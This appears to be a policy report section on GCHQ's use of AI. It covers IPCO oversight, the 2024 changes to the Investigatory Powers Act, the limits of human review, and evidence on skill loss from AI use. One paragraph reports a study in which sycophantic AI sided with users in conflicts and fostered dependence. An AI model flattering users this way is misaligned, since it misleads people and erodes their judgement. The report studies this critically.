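IPCO's Technology Advisory Panel, a group of outside experts, published the *AI Proportionality Assessment Aid* (2025), a list of questions for people who build or use AI models. The list draws on work by Janjeva, Calder and Oswald (2023) for the Alan Turing Institute on how automated analysis intrudes on privacy. One question is whether human judgement is involved when an AI system's output triggers more data collection. If the agent automatically searched the records of all eleven contacts, found eleven new people in each, and then searched those people's records with the same result, it would reach 1,331 people in the last round alone.

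That seems a good place to require approval. However, the panel's questions aren't IPCO policy, and IPCO (2025) said they don't replace the Act's proportionality test. An agency could ignore them without necessarily breaking any rule.

### What changed in 2024

Parliament amended the Act in 2024, and most of the changes took effect that October. The most important changes for AI concern bulk personal datasets, which are mostly about people of no interest to the agencies. Spyscape's *Spy AI* explains that an agency normally needs a minister's warrant and a commissioner's approval to keep and examine such a dataset.

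A lighter process now applies to datasets in which people have little or no expectation of privacy. A public company register might be one example. The head of the agency can authorise these datasets instead of a minister. A commissioner can also approve a whole category, and the agency can then add datasets that fit it. The *Independent Review of the Investigatory Powers Act 2016* (Anderson, 2023) had endorsed a lighter process, with conditions.

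IPCO had doubts about how the agencies first defined their categories. It also partly disagreed with the government's draft guidance, which suggested that how a dataset is used, for example to build machine learning models, could affect how much privacy people expect. IPCO agreed that the use matters, but said that building a model might be a reason to expect more privacy, depending on what the model is for. This seems right, because using a company register to teach software that two spellings are the same name is fairly harmless, but using it to predict which owners are smugglers is not.

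The amendments also require a double-lock warrant when an agency examines a dataset that somebody else holds. The agency often won't know exactly what the dataset contains. IPCO warned that auditing this access may be technically impossible, or undesirable because the agency doesn't want to leave a trail of the people it is interested in. An AI agent could run thousands of searches on such a dataset, and anyone reviewing them later would depend on the agency having kept a good log of its own.

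### What inspectors can find

Sir Brian Leveson, the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, oversees more than 600 public authorities. His office, IPCO, carried out 393 inspections in 2024, including 36 of the intelligence agencies and the Ministry of Defence. Members of its technology panel joined inspections at GCHQ, MI5 and MI6. IPCO found generally good compliance. In 2023, however, the foreign secretary refused to let Leveson see certain documents, the first such refusal by any public authority. Leveson challenged the decision and received the documents in September 2024.

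IPCO has also had to do more work with fewer resources. Its budget for 2025/26 was about 4% lower than the year before. In October 2024 it went from 15 judicial commissioners working 90 days a year to 13 working 80, cutting their total from 1,350 days to 1,040. IPCO says this hasn't affected its authorisation service. But it described AI as a new challenge, and it will need skilled people to inspect AI systems properly.

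Its next annual report, for 2025, criticised GCHQ much more seriously. *British spy agency cannot account for thousands of data storage devices* (Martin, 2026) reported that GCHQ had lost track of thousands of USB sticks, hard drives and similar items. Some may contain data that agencies collected under the Act, though IPCO didn't allege that any had reached an adversary. GCHQ acknowledged that its tracking system had not been robust enough.

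In this case, inspectors found an embarrassing fault and published it. But they had raised the underlying problems several years earlier, which shows that reviewing decisions afterwards can find a fault without getting it fixed quickly. Such reviews also depend on good records. To find out why an agent searched for a particular man, an inspector needs a log of what the agent did, which version of the model it used and who approved each step.

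Anyone, including an agency's current or former staff, can also report serious concerns to IPCO, which received three such reports in 2024. A CHART fellow who believed an AI tool was leading GCHQ to misuse its surveillance powers could presumably use this route. It is narrower than the independent commissioner the Law Commission proposed, because a tool can badly mislead analysts without GCHQ misusing those powers.

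### Privacy International's legal objections

In November 2026 Privacy International concluded that British law doesn't control the agencies' use of AI well enough. It found that the agencies can claim exemptions from safeguards in data protection, human rights and equality law, and that the Investigatory Powers Act has serious gaps. It wants the law to ban some uses of AI, especially in automated decision-making.

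The exemptions matter because ordinary data protection law comes close to giving people a right to a human decision. *Data protection and privacy risks*, guidance from the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, says people can contest certain automated decisions and ask for a human to intervene. The regulator expects organisations that use AI agents to make this intervention effective and meaningful. The owner of an honest firm might be able to use this right if a bank's software wrongly refused him a loan, but an agency could claim an exemption if its software wrongly linked him to smugglers.

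Privacy International also argues that AI weakens existing safeguards because models retain what they learn and their reasoning is hard to follow. For example, an agency might delete customs files when the law requires it but keep a model trained on them. The model could still contain some of the names in the files, or at least patterns that the agency could not have found without the files.

The government doesn't seem to have answered these findings directly. A week after they were published, the security minister, Dan Jarvis, defended the powers in general as supporting public safety, according to EconoTimes' *UK Minister Defends Investigatory Powers as Act's 10th Anniversary Nears* (2026). He cited more than 350,000 authorisations for targeted data in 2025, and IPCO counted four serious errors that year. The government had called IPCO's previous report positive in a statement reproduced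 by Parallel Parliament (2025).

Four serious errors is a low number, but it includes only errors that somebody noticed. If software repeatedly ranks innocent people too high, each selection may look reasonable by itself, and the errors may go unreported.

The inspectors' position is somewhere between the two. IPCO says British oversight has become a benchmark for other countries, but also that the law is a "complex patchwork" and the Act needs longer-term reform. One gap it has named is that no law requires GCHQ to refer legally privileged material it receives from a foreign partner to a judicial commissioner. GCHQ does so voluntarily.

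Privacy International's *Artificial Intelligence Agencies* goes further and says the agencies use AI with "few guardrails or consequences". That seems too strong for a system with double-lock warrants and regular inspections. The narrower claim that the Act has gaps in how it covers AI is much more convincing, particularly for what happens between the warrant and the inspection.

A ban on automated decisions could close part of that gap, but much depends on what counts as automated. If an analyst clicks "approve" beside each name the software suggests, a person has formally made the decision. The ban would achieve little unless the analyst had to consider each name before approving it.

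### Is a human in the loop a safeguard?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy, compared 41 policies that tell people to oversee government algorithms with the evidence on how people behave. He concluded that people are mostly unable to do what the policies ask of them. He also thought the policies could make matters worse, because officials can adopt a faulty system more easily if they can point to a person who is supposed to catch its mistakes.

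When an automated system fails, the nearest human operator may get the blame. Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist, called this a "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 article. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's account, the operator absorbs the blame and so protects the technology and the organisation behind it. One of her cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. The autopilot disconnected after ice blocked the plane's speed sensors, and the pilots suddenly had to take over in confusing conditions. They made mistakes, but public accounts focused on those mistakes more than on the design that had left the pilots in that position.

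Newer evidence on AI agents mostly supports Green. At the software company that He and colleagues studied until April 2026, human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment as AI increased their number. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* tested a better display of an agent's steps. People found errors faster with it and felt more confident, but their final decisions were not meaningfully more accurate. CHART should test whether working intelligence analysts would do as badly, since neither result proves that they would.

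Human approval is still valuable even if it catches few errors, partly because it limits scale. If an agency needs ten minutes of an official's time for every name it adds to a watchlist, it can't add a million names. Automating the check would remove that limit, even if the software made fewer mistakes than the official.

Another benefit of review is that people prepare a case more carefully when they know someone will read it. In 2024 judicial commissioners approved 141 of 144 requests to keep legally privileged material. The 2% refusal rate could mean that the commissioners are too deferential or that officials don't send them weak requests. This benefit doesn't carry over fully to AI, because a ranking system produces the same list whether or not anyone will check it.

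Human checking also reduces privacy, because anyone looking for what the software missed has to read messages it classified as harmless. If an agency had people check everything, they would read a great many innocent messages. The Technology Advisory Panel therefore asks whether human inspection is minimal as well as feasible.

### Four hundred outputs a day

Suppose an AI system produces 400 outputs a day, each linking a person to a company, and it takes three minutes to check one properly. Checking them all would take 20 hours. One analyst working an eight-hour day without a break could check 160, leaving 240 unchecked.

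Her manager could tell her to approve all 400, which gives her 72 seconds for each. If 5% of the outputs are wrong, there are 20 errors a day. Spending three minutes on each of 160 outputs and catching 80% of their errors, she would find about six. Spending 72 seconds on each of the 400 and catching only 30%, she would also find about six. About 14 errors get through either way, but if she checks all 400, she will have approved every one of those errors.

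The office could hire two more people, but if next year's system produces 4,000 outputs a day, it would need 25 analysts to check them. IPCO could have a similar problem with its own work. It says it will keep a human in the loop as it explores AI tools, but it authorised more than 300,000 applications and warrants in 2024, or roughly 1,200 every working day.

Sampling takes much less time. The analyst can check 40 randomly chosen outputs a day in two hours. She won't correct most of the errors, but after 20 working days she will have checked 800 outputs and can estimate the error rate to within about 1.5 percentage points. If a new version of the model doubled the rate from 5% to 10%, she would probably notice within about a week. Sampling is a good way to supervise the system, but it doesn't help a person who was wrongly linked in an output she didn't check.

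So the office should also match its checks to the stakes. One possible day looks like this:

| What the output is for | Outputs | Checked | Minutes each | Total minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It could lead to action against a person | 20 | 20 | 10 | 200 |
| It will go into a report | 80 | 80 | 3 | 240 |
| Background only | 300 | 20, at random | 2 | 40 |
| Total | 400 | 120 | | 480 |

This takes exactly eight hours. The analyst checks fewer outputs than before but spends more than three times as long on each one that could get someone arrested.

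The sorting is the weak point. If the AI system does it, a dangerous mistake may end up under "background", where it has only a one in 15 chance of being checked. An output can also change category later, when a colleague finds the link in a file and uses it to justify a search. A simple precaution is to mark every unchecked link as unchecked and require a full check before anyone acts on it.

### Who answers for the honest man's shipments?

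If one of the wrong links concerns the owner of an honest firm, customs officers might stop his shipments for six months. The analyst's name is on the approval, so she would be the easiest person to blame. Whether that would be fair depends on what she could have done.

If the owner's passport record was on her screen and clearly showed that he was a different man, the mistake is largely hers. If her manager gave her 72 seconds for each link, it is largely the manager's. If the office tested the tool only on British names and then used it on Russian ones, the official who accepted those tests is more responsible than either of them. If the supplier knew about the fault and hid it, the supplier should answer for the mistake too.

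When responsibility is divided like this, everyone may blame someone else. The office can reduce this risk by having one senior official sign for the whole arrangement before anyone uses the tool. The official would sign for the test results, the number of outputs each checker will see, the share of planted errors that checkers caught in a trial, and the name of the person who can switch the tool off. The analyst would still answer for carelessness, but not for a workload that made careful checking impossible.

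Green similarly proposed that agencies should have to justify using an algorithm at all, and produce evidence that people can oversee it in the way the agency plans. The public would review this justification before the agency could go ahead. GCHQ could hardly publish all of its evidence, but it could show the evidence to IPCO and publish the general rules, including which decisions always need a person's approval. Those rules would also make Metreweli's phrase about key decisions more specific.

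None of this helps the owner much unless somebody tells him about the mistake. He can complain to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, a court that hears surveillance cases, but he first has to suspect that an agency caused his trouble. If nobody at the agency notices the wrong link, he may blame the delay on slow customs officers. IPCO can inform people about serious errors that have harmed them, but says it rarely does.

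## Does working with AI erode people's skills?

Linguists can catch mistakes in a machine translation because they have spent years translating, and analysts can tell when a link between two names looks wrong because they have traced hundreds of them. AI now does much of the work that taught them these skills. If they lose the skills, or their successors never gain them, human review will catch fewer mistakes even if its rules stay the same.

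People use "deskilling" for at least three different harms. A linguist may lose an ability because she has stopped using it. A recruit who has always had machine translation may never gain that ability, which some medical researchers call "never-skilling". A linguist who still has the ability may not think hard about the email in front of her because the AI's version looks fine. This last linguist could do better tomorrow if she had a reason to, whereas the recruit might need years of training. An office that only counts missed mistakes can't tell which of these harms is occurring.

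### Bainbridge's argument

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation can make the remaining human work harder. Engineers automate whatever they know how to automate, and leave people to watch the machine and take over when it fails. Operators then handle the rare, difficult cases without the routine ones that used to keep them in practice. The first people to supervise a machine may cope well because they learned the job by hand, but their successors won't have that advantage. Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice.

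Her argument fits GCHQ's planned cyber defence agents well. If the agents handle every ordinary attack, staff may have to take over only once or twice a year, probably in an emergency. It fits translation less well. Suppose a linguist used to translate 40 emails a day, two of them difficult. If AI takes the 38 easy ones and nothing else changes, she loses 95% of her practice. But if GCHQ uses AI to get through 20 times as much material, she could spend all day on difficult emails and become better at them. A new recruit would still struggle, because few people can learn a language by starting with difficult emails.

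### Do experienced people lose their skills?

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel. AI can mark suspected growths on the screen. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres did without AI, comparing the three months before the centres introduced AI with the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 procedures before and 22.4% of 648 after.

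*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning, found no other direct evidence of deskilling. It gives the fall an uncertainty range of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The study that measured the fall was observational, so a change in the patients or the season could explain some of it.

A Norwegian trial has since found no lasting effect. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked for several months without AI, then with it, then without it again. This table gives the share of colonoscopies in which the doctors found a growth of at least 5 mm.

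| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors seem to have kept part of their gain, but the retained gain disappears after adjusting for differences between patients. Three of these doctors did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase, so the trial could easily have missed a small effect in that group.

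The two studies may both be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other patients, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the decline may fade once doctors stop using AI. If so, the Polish doctors may have been looking less carefully rather than losing a skill. The experienced Norwegian doctors may also never have come to depend on the AI, since it didn't help them find more growths. A third study, which Pedersen and colleagues cite, lasted three years and found no decline in doctors' performance in colonoscopies without AI, though the doctors may have been improving with experience anyway.

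GCHQ's analysts are more like the Polish doctors, because they will probably use AI for most of their work and only sometimes have to do without it. The Polish result is therefore more relevant to them. It is also the more worrying result, though the evidence for it is weaker.

### Do beginners learn less?

Randomised experiments give better evidence about people who are still learning. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with Trio, a set of programming tools that none of them had used. Half had access to an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. All 52 then took a quiz without AI.

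The group with AI scored about 50% and the group without it about 65%. The paper gives the gap as 17%, but 4.15 points out of 27 is closer to 15%. The AI group wasn't significantly faster either, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant.

The gap was largest on questions about finding and fixing errors. People without AI typically ran into three errors during the tasks, compared with one for people with AI, so they got more practice. This is a problem because finding the AI's mistakes is a large part of people's job once it writes the code.

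Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in three larger experiments, reported in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*. Participants worked through a series of problems, and those who had AI lost access to it without warning for the last three.

| Last three problems | People | Solved after using AI | Solved by people who never had it |
|---|---|---|---|
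| Fractions, first experiment | 305 | 57% | 74% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 585 | 71% | 77% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% | 89% |

The first result probably exaggerates the harm. The researchers excluded people who couldn't solve the early problems, but some weak participants in the AI group got through by copying the AI's answers. The second experiment fixed this by testing everyone beforehand, and the gap shrank to six points. People who had used AI also skipped more of the last three problems in all three experiments, but in the second and largest experiment the difference could be due to chance.

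These sessions lasted about 15 minutes, the test followed immediately, and participants earned the same whether they tried or not. An analyst whose assessment might lead to an arrest has much more reason to persist.

### When AI helps people learn

How people use AI seems to matter a great deal. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, the four people who left everything to the assistant finished in 19.5 minutes on average and scored 39%. Seven others asked it only about concepts, took 22 minutes and scored 65%, the same as people without AI.

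But people chose how to use the assistant, and those who asked good questions may have been better learners anyway. The second fractions experiment suggests this is a real problem. People who mostly asked the AI for answers later solved 65% of problems alone, and people who asked for hints solved 76%. Those who had the AI but ignored it solved 89%, well above the 77% for people who never had it. Neither of the last two groups had any help, so the difference probably reflects who chose to ignore the AI.

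A better method is to assign the type of help at random. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) describes an experiment by Bastani and colleagues (2025) with about 1,000 secondary school students. Students with an ordinary AI assistant did 48% better on mathematics practice problems than students without AI, but 17% worse in an exam taken without it. An assistant that gave hints rather than solutions raised practice scores by 127%, but it didn't improve exam scores or detectably harm them.

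Other studies have found that people did learn more with AI:

- Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, had undergraduates write an essay on an unfamiliar topic. Those with AI did better in a test without it, and a smaller gain remained a week later. The gain faded for students who had let the AI write for them.
- Kumar and colleagues (2026), as Fan reports, had 968 people practise responding to others with empathy while an AI judged their attempts and advised them. They improved by nearly one standard deviation on most measures, which is a very large effect.
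- Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied call-centre staff who used an AI assistant. When the assistant broke down, they still worked faster than before they had it.

The results conflict less than they appear to. In the essay experiment, AI took over some of the writing, so students spent more time reading and searching, and the test covered the topic. In the programming experiment, AI took over the work that the quiz tested. People seem to learn the parts of the work they still do themselves. Fan considers this a strong candidate explanation but not an established one, because no experiment has randomly assigned whether the person or the AI does the thinking.

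An analyst who uses AI to find the firm's customs records and then studies them herself may therefore learn more about smuggling than one who spends the morning searching for them. If the AI also interprets the records, she may learn very little.

### Do people think less hard with AI?

Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, asked 319 knowledge workers when they think critically while using AI, and collected 936 examples from their jobs. People who were more confident in the AI reported less critical thinking, while those who were more confident in their own ability reported more. Participants also said their thinking had shifted towards checking the AI's output and fitting it into their work.

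Because the survey relied on people's own accounts, it can't show that AI made anyone think less. People may trust AI more with easy tasks, which need less thought anyway. They may also fail to notice when they stop thinking critically. Still, the finding about self-confidence is a reason to worry about new analysts, who have had little chance to learn what they can do alone.

Together, the Polish, programming and survey studies suggest that people often put less effort into the parts of a task that AI handles, and that many do worse at those parts soon afterwards if they have to manage alone. None of the three studies followed the same people long enough to show whether years of this would destroy their skills. Barcaui (2025), whom Fan cites, found that students who had studied with a chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower than others in a surprise test 45 days later. That gap is long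 for this kind of experiment but very short compared with an analyst's career. The colonoscopy research has lasted longer, but spotting a growth on a screen is a much narrower skill than assessing a hostile group's plans.

None of these studies tested intelligence analysts. Fan argues that nobody can yet say whether AI is eroding skills across a whole population, because the companies with millions of users don't measure what those users can do alone. GCHQ likewise can't tell whether its staff are losing skills if it measures only the work they do with AI.

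### "Human-like AI tools"

The University of Manchester's announcement also mentions "human-like AI tools", which probably means assistants that converse much like a colleague. Such tools may affect how staff get on with one another as well as their skills.

*No Person Is an Island* (Tang, Koopman and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 166 engineers at a Taiwanese biomedical company over three weeks. Those who more often worked with AI reported more loneliness, and their families reported that they slept worse and drank more after work. Their colleagues also rated them as more helpful, perhaps because the engineers were looking for company. The study predates today's conversational assistants, which might relieve loneliness or make it worse.

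*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) provides newer evidence on attachment, though not from workplaces. In the study, 981 people used ChatGPT for four weeks. The heaviest users were lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable. The researchers didn't decide who used it heavily, so lonely people may simply have used it more.

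Deference is probably a greater risk for an intelligence agency than attachment. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Cheng, Lee and colleagues found that when an AI took people's side in a personal conflict, they trusted it more and became less willing to make peace with the other person. An analyst who disagrees with a colleague about the freight agent could ask an AI which of them is right, be told that she is, and never have the argument that would have exposed her mistake.

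Junior staff may also lose contact with senior ones. *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026) reports interviews about junior software developers. In 12 of the 13 accounts, juniors had stopped asking senior colleagues how to write something, because they got the answer from AI. They still asked about the project's conventions, business rules and the overall design. This saves senior staff a lot of time and leaves them the questions they are best placed to answer. But a simple question also lets a senior analyst notice that a recruit has misunderstood something important, and gives the recruit an excuse to talk to her.

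### If AI does the junior work, who becomes the senior analyst?

New analysts have traditionally done much of the summarising, searching and tidying of records. These are the tasks AI does best, so an office may decide it needs fewer recruits. Fan notes that economists have begun to model this problem, in which automating junior tasks removes the way people learn things that nobody has written down.

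Suppose an office has 40 senior analysts and loses four a year. A recruit takes eight years to become senior, and half leave before then, so the office must recruit eight people a year. In 2027 it gives most of the junior work to AI and starts recruiting only four. Nothing seems wrong until 2035, when two people a year become senior instead of four. By the end of 2039 the office is ten senior analysts short. Even if it doubles its recruitment as soon as it notices the problem in 2035, the extra recruits won't become senior until 2043.

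The office might need fewer senior analysts by then, if AI makes each of them much more productive, but it would have to guess this eight years ahead. If it guessed wrong, it would find it harder than a software company to hire experienced people, because GCHQ has few competitors to hire from and has to vet everyone it takes on.

Whether employers in general are already hiring fewer young people because of AI is unclear:

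- In the United States, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (August 2026) found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers.
- In France, permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but the number in work hasn't discernibly fallen, according to the Banque de France's *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (October 2026).
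- In Canada, a Statistics Canada study found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, as Head Topics reported in November 2026. Hiring of young people also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI.

The French figures are consistent with employers keeping their staff and hiring fewer new people, which is how a shortage of senior people would begin. The Canadian result suggests that something other than AI, such as a weak economy, may explain much of the fall. None of these studies is about intelligence agencies, which have different budgets and reasons to recruit.

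AI may also let recruits start on harder work sooner. In a survey of 331 Microsoft developers (Choudhuri, 2026, *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before*), 37% described doing work that had previously been beyond their reach. Some said they had learned new skills with AI. These are self-reports, and people who rely on AI can easily mistake its abilities for their own. But if the reports are even partly right, GCHQ should consider changing what recruits do, as well as how many it hires.

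### Which skills can people give up?

Some skills aren't worth keeping. Few offices now need anyone who can take shorthand, and no one expects analysts to practise long division. Maintaining an old skill takes time that staff could spend learning a new one, such as testing an AI system.

An office can reasonably give up a skill if people can check the AI's work without it and the office could manage without the AI for as long as relearning the skill would take. For example, analysts could stop memorising the exact commands for searching a database, because they can usually see whether the results are relevant and could relearn the commands in a week. Reading Russian doesn't meet these conditions, because someone who can't read it can't properly check a translation, and learning it takes years. The American block on Anthropic's best models shows that an office could realistically lose an AI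 system overnight.

Summarising is a harder case. An experienced analyst can probably stop writing summaries, because she can check one against the original without writing her own. But a recruit may learn what matters in a report by deciding what to leave out. Liu and colleagues similarly point out that a calculator can handle fractions, but students still need fractions to learn algebra. So the office might let senior analysts delegate summaries to AI while requiring recruits to write their own for the first year or two.

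It also doesn't need every person to keep every skill. If AI does most routine translation from a language, six practised linguists may be enough backup where there used to be thirty, as long as they aren't all close to retirement.

### How can an office preserve the rest?

The best-supported way to help people learn is to have them attempt a task before they see the AI's answer, although much of the evidence is indirect. In the experiment on empathy, people improved a great deal when the AI commented on their own attempts. The comments need to be specific. Fan describes a semester-long trial in which the odds of students revising their work were nearly three times as high after direct advice as after prompts that only asked them to reflect. A recruit could translate five emails each morning, then have the AI show her where its version differs and why. A linguist would have to check some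 of these comparisons, or the recruit may learn the AI's mistakes.

Regular practice without AI is the obvious remedy for experienced staff. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period each shift, or giving them time on a simulator. The Norwegian trial is mildly encouraging, since doctors who went back to working without AI did about as well as before. Nobody seems to have tested how much practice is enough. Two hours a week would take about 5% of a linguist's time, and she could practise on real but less urgent emails.

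The office would have to switch the AI off during practice, not just ask people to ignore it. In an early trial run of the programming experiment, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. In the next trial run, after stricter warnings, about 25% still did.

There is even less direct evidence for rotation, in which staff spend several months in a team that works without AI. The Norwegian trial resembled it, but had no comparison group that kept using AI throughout. Rotation might suit a skill that only some people need to keep. It would also give the office a team that could keep working if its AI system failed, although that team would be slower in the meantime and its members might feel left behind.

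Regular tests without AI are mainly a way to find out whether the other remedies are working, which an office can't judge from ordinary work. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), a study using logic puzzles, found that people consistently did better with AI help than they later did alone. Without AI, those who had asked for help solved 3.42 items a minute, compared with 3.86 for those who hadn't, though weaker solvers may have been more likely to ask. Tests may also help preserve a skill, because people tend to remember things longer when they have to work to recall them.

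The planted messages used to check what a filter misses could also test the staff. Twice a year, 20 analysts could each search a batch of unranked messages containing 25 planted ones. If the share they found fell from 80% to 70%, the decline would almost certainly be real, because each result would rest on 500 planted messages. A fall from 20 to 17 for one analyst could easily be luck. The office should therefore use the results to decide how much practice everyone needs, not to rank individuals. Analysts who thought a bad score could harm their careers would also have a good reason to train for the test instead of the job.
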